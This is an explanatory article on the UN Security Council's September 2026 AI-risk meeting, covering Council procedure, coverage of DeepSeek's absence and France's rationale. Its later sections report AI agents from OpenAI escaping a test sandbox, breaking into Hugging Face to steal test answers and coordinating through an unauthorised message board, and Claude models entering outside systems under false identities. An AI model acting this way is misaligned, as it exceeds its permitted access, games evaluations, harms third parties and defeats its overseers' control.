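# DeepSeek and the UN Security Council's September 2026 Meeting on AI Risks

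## What is a Security Council briefing, and how had the Council dealt with AI before?

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, met in New York to discuss artificial intelligence. France, which chaired the Council that month, had called the meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, named four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the chief executives of the American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. None came from a Chinese company, although the day before the meeting Reuters had reported, citing two sources, that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, was expected to brief the Council that week.

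DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023 with the fund's money. It publishes open-weight models, so anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model, and the company cannot recall copies. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under 6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments. About a week after the release, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value.

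### Who sits on the Council and who may address it

Five of the Council's members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. A decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that abstains or is absent does not block the decision. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide to the Council's practice by Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York.

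The presidency passes to another member each month, in English alphabetical order. Formally, the president calls and chairs meetings, approves the provisional agenda and gives speakers the floor. In practice, each president also adds its own events to the month's programme after consulting the other members, and all three of the Council's formal meetings on AI before 2026 began this way. The president usually sets out the theme and the questions for members to address in a concept note, which can come late. The British letter announcing the first AI meeting, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), was dated four days before the event.

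The Council invites briefers under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which lets it ask members of the Secretariat (the UN's own staff) or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" for information or other help with a matter before it. The rule sets no test of nationality, rank or independence, so a company executive can qualify as easily as a professor. Normally the president reads out the names at the start of the meeting, and the invitations stand if nobody objects. Any earlier list of briefers is provisional, though the lists that Security Council Report published a day before the 2023 and 2025 AI meetings matched the people who spoke.

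An objection leads to a procedural vote. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer highlights question*, counted three occasions on which such a vote had kept out a person proposed explicitly under rule 39:

- In 1981 France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to hear a Namibian political party, and only six members voted for it.
- In 2018 Russia proposed a speaker from a separatist entity in Ukraine and cast the only vote in favour.
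- In October 2020 Russia, this time as president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, for a meeting on Syria. Three members voted for Bustani, six voted against and six abstained.

After the third vote the Russian ambassador read out Bustani's prepared remarks anyway, as part of Russia's own statement.

Under these rules, neither the United States nor China could have vetoed a briefing by DeepSeek or OpenAI. But if any member had objected to a speaker, France would have needed nine votes in favor to invite that person, and abstentions would not have counted toward the nine.

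### Briefings, debates and decisions

A briefing is one of several kinds of Security Council meeting, which differ mainly in who may speak and what the public can later find out about them. The Handbook describes practice as of mid-2019.

| Format | Who speaks | Openness and record |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | UN officials or other invited speakers, then Council members; sometimes the state under discussion | Public, with an official record |
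| Open debate | Council members and any briefers, plus other UN members that ask to take part, without a vote | Public, with an official record |
| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and the states, organisations or other speakers they invite; the president presides | Private, no official record |
| Arria-formula meeting | Whoever the convening member or members invite; the full Council need not agree, and some members may stay away | Open or closed; many open ones are online; no written record |

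The last format is named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who in 1992 wanted colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest's eyewitness account of the war. No existing format allowed the priest to brief them privately, so Arria invited the members for coffee in the delegates' lounge. Members still use the format when they can't get a formal meeting approved. In March 2018, a proposal to hold a meeting with the UN's human rights chief on Syria fell one vote short of the nine it needed, and members quickly arranged an Arria-formula meeting instead.

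A briefing does not automatically lead to a resolution or statement; someone has to draft a text and negotiate it. A resolution is the Council's strongest instrument and needs nine votes and no veto. A presidential statement is also a formal decision, but it requires consensus, so any member, elected or permanent, can hold it up. A press statement requires consensus too, but does not count as a decision. On 11 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), members were about to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks in which new language on technology was one of the difficulties.

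A briefing therefore binds nobody. If a company's chief executive proposes a treaty, a testing regime or a ban, no government has to act on it. The speaker does get the attention of fifteen governments at once, a place in the public record and, quite often, a reply. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that when states repeat a concept such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in General Assembly resolutions and elsewhere, they help to build customary international law, the body of rules that grows out of what states do and accept as legally required. This is plausible for autonomous weapons, where the phrase has been in diplomatic use for years. It is less plausible for the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because governments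 have yet to settle on a common phrase or a common practice there. Only states make customary law, so a briefer's words count in law only if governments take them up.

According to the same paper, the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, and its permanent members do not agree enough to create a new subsidiary body or a standing agenda item. The Charter gives the Council a stronger role on paper, since Article 26 makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council created a commission for conventional arms in 1947, but Cold War rivalry stopped the commission's work, and the Council dissolved it in 1952. The Council has played no substantive part in arms regulation since then, according to the Handbook. So at present the Council can offer little on AI beyond discussion.

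### The first formal meeting, July 2023

China's ambassador told the Council in 2023 that AI was first brought to the Council's attention at an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, which China had hosted during its presidency in 2021. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, as a signature event of the British presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired it. The official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), lists two briefers under rule 39 besides Secretary-General António Guterres: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

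An AI company and a scientist from a Chinese state institution had both briefed the Council three years before Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2026. But a Chinese AI company would have been new to these meetings.

Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies, an unusual position for a company's founder and perhaps more persuasive for that reason. Clark compared developers to people building engines without understanding the science of combustion. There were no standards for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety, Clark said, and without them companies would always know more than the governments dealing with them. Clark wanted states to invest in evaluation before ambitious policy.

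Zeng, who spoke in a personal capacity, went further on the dangers, telling the Council that current systems were information-processing tools without real understanding, so nobody should trust them with life-and-death decisions. Zeng also said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, because no one had found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. Zeng suggested a Council working group on AI for peace and security, but three years later the Council had no body of its own for AI.

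Newspapers picked up a remark by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports China warning that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the official English record has Zhang asking for principles that would keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". Both are translations of the same remark, which Zhang made in Chinese. Zhang also said that humankind must be able to press the pause button at critical moments, and that leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies with serious negative consequences. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others. The American representative said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people.

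Members disagreed most about whether the subject belonged in the Council at all. Brazil's ambassador thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security matter, and preferred the General Assembly for any long-term discussion. Ghana agreed that rule-making should not be "the preserve of the Security Council". Switzerland and Malta wanted the Council to watch developments and anticipate threats. Mozambique said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use.

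### Two more formal meetings

The closest the Council came to a decision in this period was a presidential statement on science and technology, which Switzerland drafted and the Council adopted on 21 October 2024. In it, members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically. When Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the Council's documents on AI in August 2025, the statement was the only decision on the list, and there was no resolution.

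The United States convened the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair. The outside briefers were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who called for public investment and a multilateral research institute. LeCun's view was nearly the opposite of Zeng's. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), he saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He also recommended Meta's own approach to releasing models, arguing that free and open-source models would inevitably dominate and saying that users had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times. He added that current systems could not really reason or plan. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model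 like Llama whose selling point was step-by-step reasoning.

Members disagreed more sharply over the Council's role at this meeting. According to Digital Watch's summary, Russia opposed the Council treating AI as a separate subject and accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance. China objected to rules written by a small number of countries. The United States pointed to an international network of AI safety institutes that it had launched.

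An open debate on AI was the signature event of South Korea's Council presidency in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it. Governments outside the Council can ask to speak at an open debate, and this one began on 24 September and continued on two further days, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The briefers were Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, and none represented a company.

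Bengio gave the Council its fullest account so far of the risks from highly capable AI systems. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session, records him saying that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, and that scientists still did not know how to make such systems follow instructions reliably. He named three risks: concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, in which a system fails to act as people intend and, at the extreme, AI could irreversibly escape anyone's control. He said any agreement between countries would need technical means of verification, as nuclear agreements had, because countries may not trust one another. Choi was more worried about who could take part, since a handful of companies in a few countries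 build the most advanced models, and wanted research into smaller systems that others could afford to develop.

Members broadly agreed that AI could both help and harm the Council's work. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day before the debate, described them as still divided on what the Council should do about AI. Some thought the Council had to keep up with technology to prevent threats. Others preferred to address AI in the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia worried about pre-empting the results of ongoing UN talks on autonomous weapons and the security of information technology. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* also reported disagreement at the debate over whether AI governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks.

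### The dialogue of 2 September 2026, and the count

On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes the dialogue's focus as practical applications in conflict prevention and resolution, which the centre considers the least contested part of the subject. The Council's president, in this case France, usually presides over such a dialogue. The format leaves no official record, so there is no text to compare with the positions members took at the earlier meetings.

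The French meeting of 23 September 2026 was at least the Council's fourth formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report had numbered the South Korean debate of 2025 as the third, after the British meeting of 2023 and the American one of 2024. The total could be higher, because that count stops in September 2025 and some meetings on other subjects also deal with AI. The counter-terrorism session of 11 September 2026, for example, covered militants' use of it. Some reports called the French meeting the Council's second on AI, which is wrong as a count of formal meetings. It was the second held during the General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of government and ministers are in New York, but whether those reports meant this is a guess.

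A more careful claim, that this was the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, holds up fairly well. The British meeting had "opportunities and risks" in its title. The South Korean concept note covered both reducing risks and maximising benefits, and included questions about peacekeeping and early warning alongside those about misuse. According to 尚 and 谭, France called its meeting to discuss how to respond to the risks that fast-developing AI creates for international peace and security. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reports warnings that systems might soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. But the claim applies only to the meeting's subject, because speakers had raised such risks at the Council before. Zeng spoke of extinction in 2023, and Bengio of an irreversible loss of control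 in 2025.

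## What was reported about DeepSeek, and did it speak?

DeepSeek almost certainly did not speak at the meeting. The four speakers Xinhua named match a list a French official had given the day before. The earlier report that DeepSeek would take part was cautious, but other outlets dropped much of that caution when they repeated it.

### The Reuters report of 22 September

On Tuesday 22 September, a day before the Council met, Reuters reported in an exclusive that DeepSeek was expected to speak to the Council about the risks of AI, alongside several American companies. Its sources were two people familiar with the situation. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the story that morning in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, for the technology site The Next Web.

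One of the two people supplied nearly all the detail, saying that DeepSeek and several other Chinese AI companies had been invited to speak, including Moonshot, the Alibaba-backed maker of the Kimi models. The source said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not expect to go himself, and that the plans could still change at the last minute. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had answered Reuters' requests for comment.

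The evidence for the American speakers was better, even within the same story. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Reuters the week before that Sam Altman would brief the Council in person, and diplomats told Reuters they expected senior people from Anthropic to take part. Reuters had no confirmation about DeepSeek from the company, France or the UN.

None of the coverage before the meeting named the person who would speak for DeepSeek if Liang stayed away. A day ahead, this suggested that DeepSeek might not speak, because invitations under rule 39 go to persons rather than companies. By contrast, an OpenAI executive had by then told reporters what Altman planned to say.

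Someone "familiar with the situation" could be a diplomat, a UN official or someone close to one of the companies. The source who said more knew about both Liang's plans and invitations to several competing firms. Someone involved in organising the meeting might know both, but this is a guess.

### How other outlets passed it on

Stanciuc kept the main qualifications, including the warning about late changes, and put "Reuters reports" in the headline. But further down, Stanciuc wrote that the Chinese laboratories "will be joined by their American counterparts", which presented one company's expected appearance as a definite appearance by more than one.

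The Pakistani newspaper The News International published its version less than two hours later. Its headline, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026), has no attribution. The article first describes DeepSeek and its Chinese peers as "invited to make statements and brief" the Council, and a little later describes DeepSeek as "invited to submit formal statements". Near the end, one of the sources says more plainly that the companies have been "invited to make statements", which is probably closer to what Reuters wrote. The word "submit" suggests a document sent to the Council rather than a speech, but it looks like a careless paraphrase, and it would be unwise to infer from it that DeepSeek was preparing a written statement.

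In China, Red Star News (红星新闻) published *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) on Wednesday afternoon, before dawn in New York. The reporter had looked up the Council's published schedule, which listed the session as the 10228th meeting, on "artificial intelligence and international security". The article repeats the warning that arrangements were not final. In its headline, Chinese and American AI giants are "invited to attend", but in the text, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others *would be* invited to speak. Stanciuc reported that the invitations had already been sent. The difference may come from a loose translation, or the source may have been vague about whether the companies had formal invitations yet.

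These articles used three kinds of wording, and each makes a different claim.

| Wording | What it claims | Support before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| "Expected to brief" | DeepSeek would probably speak | Two unnamed sources, one of whom warned of late changes |
| "Invited to speak" | Someone had already asked DeepSeek to speak | One of those two sources |
| "To brief", "will address" | The matter was settled | None |

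On Tuesday morning, the evidence supported the wording "expected to", attributed to Reuters' sources. "Invited to" means that an invitation had already been made, and only one person had vouched for that. It sounds more careful because people can turn down an invitation. The claim may still turn out to be true, because France could have invited DeepSeek without anyone from the company speaking. No evidence supported "will address". In headlines, "to brief" is ordinary shorthand for a planned event, but most readers will take it to mean "will".

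### The Global Times article

*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) was the last and most enthusiastic report, published by the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's official paper, the People's Daily. It went online at 9:11 on Wednesday morning, New York time, before the meeting.

The headline of Zhang's article says "invited to attend" and credits a report. The first sentence goes further and says representatives of both DeepSeek and Moonshot were "expected to brief" the Council, according to Reuters. In Stanciuc's summary, only DeepSeek was expected to brief, and Moonshot had just been invited. Zhang also left out the warning that plans could change and the fact that neither company had replied to Reuters. The names of the other participants, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face,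 came from CNBC. Zhang had in effect joined two lists of speakers, and nobody had published the combined list as the programme. Like some other articles, Zhang's also wrongly called the meeting the Council's second on AI.

Two Chinese experts gave the newspaper their views on the invitation. Liu Gang, chief economist at the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, said it might reflect a broader recognition that AI governance needs every major technology player, including those of the Global South. Chen Jing, vice president of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, argued that no country could govern the risks alone any longer, which left room for cooperation. Chen also suggested shared systems under the UN for reporting software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with China and Western countries providing technical help.

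Their case for including Chinese companies does not depend on whether DeepSeek attended, and Chen's proposal could go ahead without it. But both treated the companies' participation as a fact and drew conclusions from it about the state of global governance. Those conclusions are hard to defend when no Chinese company spoke. An invitation alone would show that France wanted Chinese companies at the meeting, but little about what anyone else wanted.

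### Who spoke on 23 September

The list of speakers reported on Tuesday included no Chinese company. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), written with the Belgian news agency Belga, quotes no document and relies on an official from France, which was organising the meeting. The official said four speakers would brief the members at the start, in this order: Yoshua Bengio, Altman, then Amodei and Delangue by remote link.

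That afternoon, a second official source, a UN spokesperson, confirmed to ABC News that Altman and Amodei would speak. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) also lists Delangue and Bengio as expected speakers and mentions no Chinese company.

Reuters changed its account before the meeting began. Its Wednesday preview, as published by The Jerusalem Post under the title *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, names the same three executives and Bengio but does not mention DeepSeek or a change of plan. If the newspaper's time stamp is in local time, this preview was online more than two hours before the Global Times article.

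It is unclear whether France's list changed on Tuesday, because The Brussels Times gave the date of the official's remarks but not the time. If the official spoke after Reuters published, a Chinese company may have dropped out that day. If the official spoke first, Reuters' sources either had outdated information or had mistaken an approach to the companies for an agreed programme.

Accounts from after the meeting match the French list. After naming the four speakers, 尚 and 谭 described what "all four" believed, which suggests the list was complete. The agency's photographs show Bengio and Altman in the chamber and Amodei and Delangue on its screens. The longer English account, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), covers those four speeches and no others. Reuters, which had broken the DeepSeek story, reported that executives of three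 AI companies had briefed the Council. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also names executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Two days earlier, the newspaper had told readers to expect DeepSeek.

Not all of the reports that agree are independent. The financial outlet Yicai, citing state television, published the sentence on the speakers from 尚 and 谭 word for word. The News International relied on Reuters for its first story and may have done so again. The stronger evidence is that an official of the host government gave four names in advance and Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same four afterwards. A speech by DeepSeek would have been a first for a Chinese AI company, and it's hard to believe that Xinhua would have covered three American companies at length and left it out.

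These are all press accounts. The Council's verbatim record of the 10228th meeting would be the formal proof. It should list everyone invited under rule 39, as the 2023 record did for Jack Clark and Yi Zeng. The UN's video of the session would also be proof.

The press accounts are weaker evidence on whether a Chinese company took part without speaking. Neither Xinhua article mentions a written statement from DeepSeek or Moonshot, or an employee of either company in China's delegation. Reporters covering the speeches would have had little reason to notice who sat behind an ambassador, so an employee could have attended silently. A written statement seems less likely, since the company or Xinhua would probably have publicised it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did speak.

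No report describes Delangue as a replacement for DeepSeek, though he may have been one. Stanciuc's summary of the Reuters exclusive does not name Delangue, whereas the French official did on the same day. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, so Delangue would have been a natural substitute if France wanted a speaker to represent open-weight AI. But France may have invited Hugging Face, which has French founders, from the start.

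### Why did no Chinese company speak?

English and Chinese news coverage, including Reuters' later stories on the meeting, contains no public explanation from DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Chinese government or France's mission to the UN. There could still be one in French-language reporting or in a statement from the French mission, which would know whom it had invited. For now, any explanation is speculative, though some fit the evidence better than others.

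France may never have issued a formal invitation. Before sending a letter, organisers often ask whether someone would be willing to speak, and Reuters' source could have called such an inquiry an invitation. The future tense in 红星新闻's article would fit this, although Stanciuc wrote that the invitations had gone out. A dated letter or email from the French mission to DeepSeek would rule this out.

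France may instead have invited the companies, which declined or did not reply in time. DeepSeek had a recent reason to avoid attention. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July the company suspended its second funding round after viral posts revealed remarks by Liang about its reliance on Nvidia's chips and China's gap in AI. Speaking to fifteen governments, including the United States, would have brought more scrutiny of the same subjects. The meeting's topic may also have been unwelcome. The News International noted that the heads of China's leading AI developers have rarely talked in public about AI deceiving people or escaping their control.

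This evidence is all circumstantial. The July episode concerns only DeepSeek, but Moonshot did not speak either, so a good explanation has to cover both companies, unless each had its own reason to stay away or Moonshot did not want to be the only Chinese company there.

A decision in Beijing would explain both absences. The timing was delicate because Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington on Thursday, and the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Chinese state media had dismissed calls to slow AI development as part of a "Cold War playbook", and ABC News reported that both Altman and Amodei had made such calls. Officials might well have preferred to leave the speaking to Fu.

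The Global Times article counts somewhat against this. A party newspaper would be unlikely to praise the companies' participation on the day of the meeting if its editors knew that the government had stopped it, but they may not have known. The praise also doesn't show that Beijing had approved the appearance, because Zhang's cited source for it was Reuters, not a Chinese official. An instruction to stay away would probably leave no public trace, so the best evidence would be a later account from someone at one of the companies or in the Chinese government.

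Another Council member could also have objected to DeepSeek speaking. An objection in the chamber would appear in the verbatim record, but one is unlikely because the French official's list already had only four names on Tuesday. A member could have objected privately before then, and France might have dropped DeepSeek early rather than risk a vote. No objection has been reported, and a government that tried to keep out DeepSeek would have risked a similar objection to OpenAI or Anthropic.

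Travel and visas explain very little, because Amodei and Delangue both spoke remotely and DeepSeek could presumably have done the same from Hangzhou. Short notice is more plausible. If the invitations went out only a few days ahead, a company might not have had time to choose a speaker and agree on a text, especially if it wanted officials to see it first. The date on the invitation would also help test this explanation.

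The most likely account is that someone approached the Chinese companies and that none had firmly accepted by the time the French official described the programme. This fits the source's warning about late changes and the lack of a named speaker, and it applies to Moonshot as well as DeepSeek. It does not show who held back. The French mission could narrow the question by saying whether it sent formal invitations, when, and what answers it received. If DeepSeek accepted and France then removed it from the list, the decision came from France or another Council member. If DeepSeek refused or never answered, the French mission might not know whether the company made that choice itself.

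## Why did France call the meeting?

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting and explained five weeks later why he had called it. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, he wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in particularly serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot thought the accidents showed that a model can act outside the limits its designers set, and France judged this risk serious enough for the Council to discuss.

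This risk is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. France also based its case on the risk of malicious use. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes "dual-use" expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

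Bengio had already described both risks to the Council in September 2025. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, a press summary of that session, lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation among the malicious uses he mentioned. His warnings then were mostly forecasts, but a year later France could point to events that had already happened.

In an essay written in late October, Barrot gave the accidents as his reason for inviting Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Altman and Amodei ran the companies whose models had got out, and Delangue ran the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. So Delangue was probably not a late substitute for DeepSeek, although Barrot was writing after the meeting and may have made the planning look tidier than it was. The accidents gave less reason to invite DeepSeek, since the ones Barrot described involved American models. Open-weight models like DeepSeek's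 are more relevant to malicious use, because users can remove the safeguards.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented accident took place from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing some of its AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

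Hugging Face published its own account that month. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first noticed the intrusion using AI that sorted through its security data and picked out related signals. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. A later count put the total at about 17,600 actions over the five days, an average of one every 25 seconds.

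Most of those actions failed, Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) later in July, but together they gradually opened a path. The company concluded that agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace the failed ones much faster. An observer quoted by Fortune found it reassuring that whenever the agent sent a cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. The observer thought the agent was working out what it could do and being fairly careful about it.

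The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said in its first statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

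On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the event was "an unprecedented incident" and an important moment for AI safety. The company promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, which its board's safety committee would oversee. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on.

The UN's Scientific Panel discussed the incident in a brief on AI agents, released as the General Assembly's session opened in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Panel described a swarm of agents that had coordinated their work through an unauthorised message board. This makes it harder to blame the incident on a single program's mistake. The brief also gave governments a UN document to cite instead of a company's blog post. But Bengio co-chairs the Panel, so his speech to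 the Council was not independent of the brief.

Another accident came before the July intrusion, which Barrot calls the first. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. A break-in at such a library can be worse than one at an ordinary website because many other programs download code from it automatically.

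Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. In Barrot's more dramatic account, several versions of Claude that were not supposed to have internet access entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code by creating false identities. He may have been describing only the most serious of the four cases.

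The last disclosure came on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister revealed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Such a database is normally less sensitive than patients' medical records, although a headline alongside iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) referred to an "infiltrated" data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The news came too late to be a reason for calling the meeting, but it gave members a fresh example.

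### Did the models or the companies fail?

Barrot treated the incidents as evidence about AI models, but Benjamin Pajot, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, thought they mainly reflected on OpenAI. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (2026), he blamed the Hugging Face incident above all on gaps in OpenAI's security settings, and accused the company of shifting its responsibility onto the technology.

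Marcus Hutchins, a hacker who now works in security, was just as unimpressed. He told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. He remarked that someone who had committed a felony would have had lawyers write the press release. He also noted that hacking law depends on whether a person *knowingly* broke in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If it didn't, nobody may have committed a crime, even though a person who did the same things on purpose would have.

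Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* took the opposite view, calling the intrusion the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and successfully carrying out an attack of this kind. The columnist worried that so few people seemed ready to accept the implications. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

These readings conflict less than their proponents suggest. Better settings would probably have kept the agents inside, so Pajot is right about the immediate cause. But weak settings explain only how the agents could leave, not why they looked for the test's answers on another company's computers. Even with perfect containment, a developer would still have a model that cheats when it gets the chance, and customers without containment will eventually use that model.

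If careless configuration fully explains the behaviour, the remedy is better security practice, which a national regulator or a court can enforce. If the behaviour comes from how developers train these models, every company that trains them in a similar way has the same problem, including companies in China, and the case for an international response is stronger. The Anthropic cases support Barrot's argument, because a second company with its own models and engineers had similar accidents in the same year. But all of the accidents seem to have happened in tests of hacking ability, where a model has both the skills and a reason to look for weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence of how the same models behave when booking flights or summarising contracts.

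### From dangerous expertise to the Security Council

France's argument about malicious use is roughly that AI models could help more groups attempt large cyberattacks or attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Few people have the knowledge these attacks require, and governments have long relied on that scarcity, together with controls on materials, to prevent them. A model that gives expert help to anyone who asks gives more groups that knowledge, including some that no threat of retaliation will deter. These attacks could cross borders or set one state against another, and preventing that is the Council's job.

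The last step is the best supported, because the Council itself took it in 2004. In Resolution 1540, it declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security, and it required every state to pass laws that keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council adopted the resolution soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist whose network had sold designs and equipment to several countries, and did not wait for a terrorist attack with one of these weapons. If a private trade in weapons knowledge fell within the Council's remit, it seems that a machine that provides such knowledge could too.

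The claim about AI is less certain. An attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which a good explanation does not supply. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Their concern deserves to be taken seriously because they had products to sell, but they had not established that the models could give such help. The known uses of AI by militants were more ordinary. Before the Council's counter-terrorism session on 11 September, Global Issues expected speakers to concentrate on the use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruiting and planning attacks.

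The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, and much of it comes from the accidents. An agent that can break into Hugging Face for a test score can presumably break into a hospital for someone who wants a ransom. According to Platformer, AI safety experts thought the July incident meant that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. The two risks France raised therefore overlap, because the same hacking skill can cause an accident or be used deliberately in an attack.

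### The September argument about slowing down

France seems to have arranged the meeting quickly. On 9 September its UN ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, gave a public talk about the month's priorities. The notice for the talk, Council on Foreign Relations' *France’s UN Security Council Presidency Priorities* (2026), mentions Palestine, Ukraine and the Security Council's operational decisions, but not AI. This is weak evidence by itself, because the notice may not cover everything France had planned. On 14 September a French diplomatic source said a meeting on AI should take place the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). OpenAI announced on 18 September that Altman would speak.

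If the Chinese companies heard about the plan at around the same time as the press, they had little more than a week to prepare. That makes short notice a somewhat more plausible explanation for their absence, although the American companies managed to attend.

France held the Security Council presidency in September, when ministers would be in New York anyway, which partly explains the timing. The public argument had also shifted by then from what went wrong in one company's test to whether the whole industry was going too fast. The accidents themselves do not explain the timing very well, since two months passed between the Hugging Face intrusion and the first mention of a meeting.

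Some of the loudest calls for a slowdown came from Amodei and Altman, whose companies were leading the field and kept building more advanced systems. ABC News reported that both also wanted the United States and China to discuss guardrails for AI. The two proposals are connected, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and American companies that slow down together may lose ground to Chinese ones. On this view, only governments can make a slowdown last. Addressing the Council, Bengio rejected this reasoning, arguing that the companies had chosen to race and could choose to stop.

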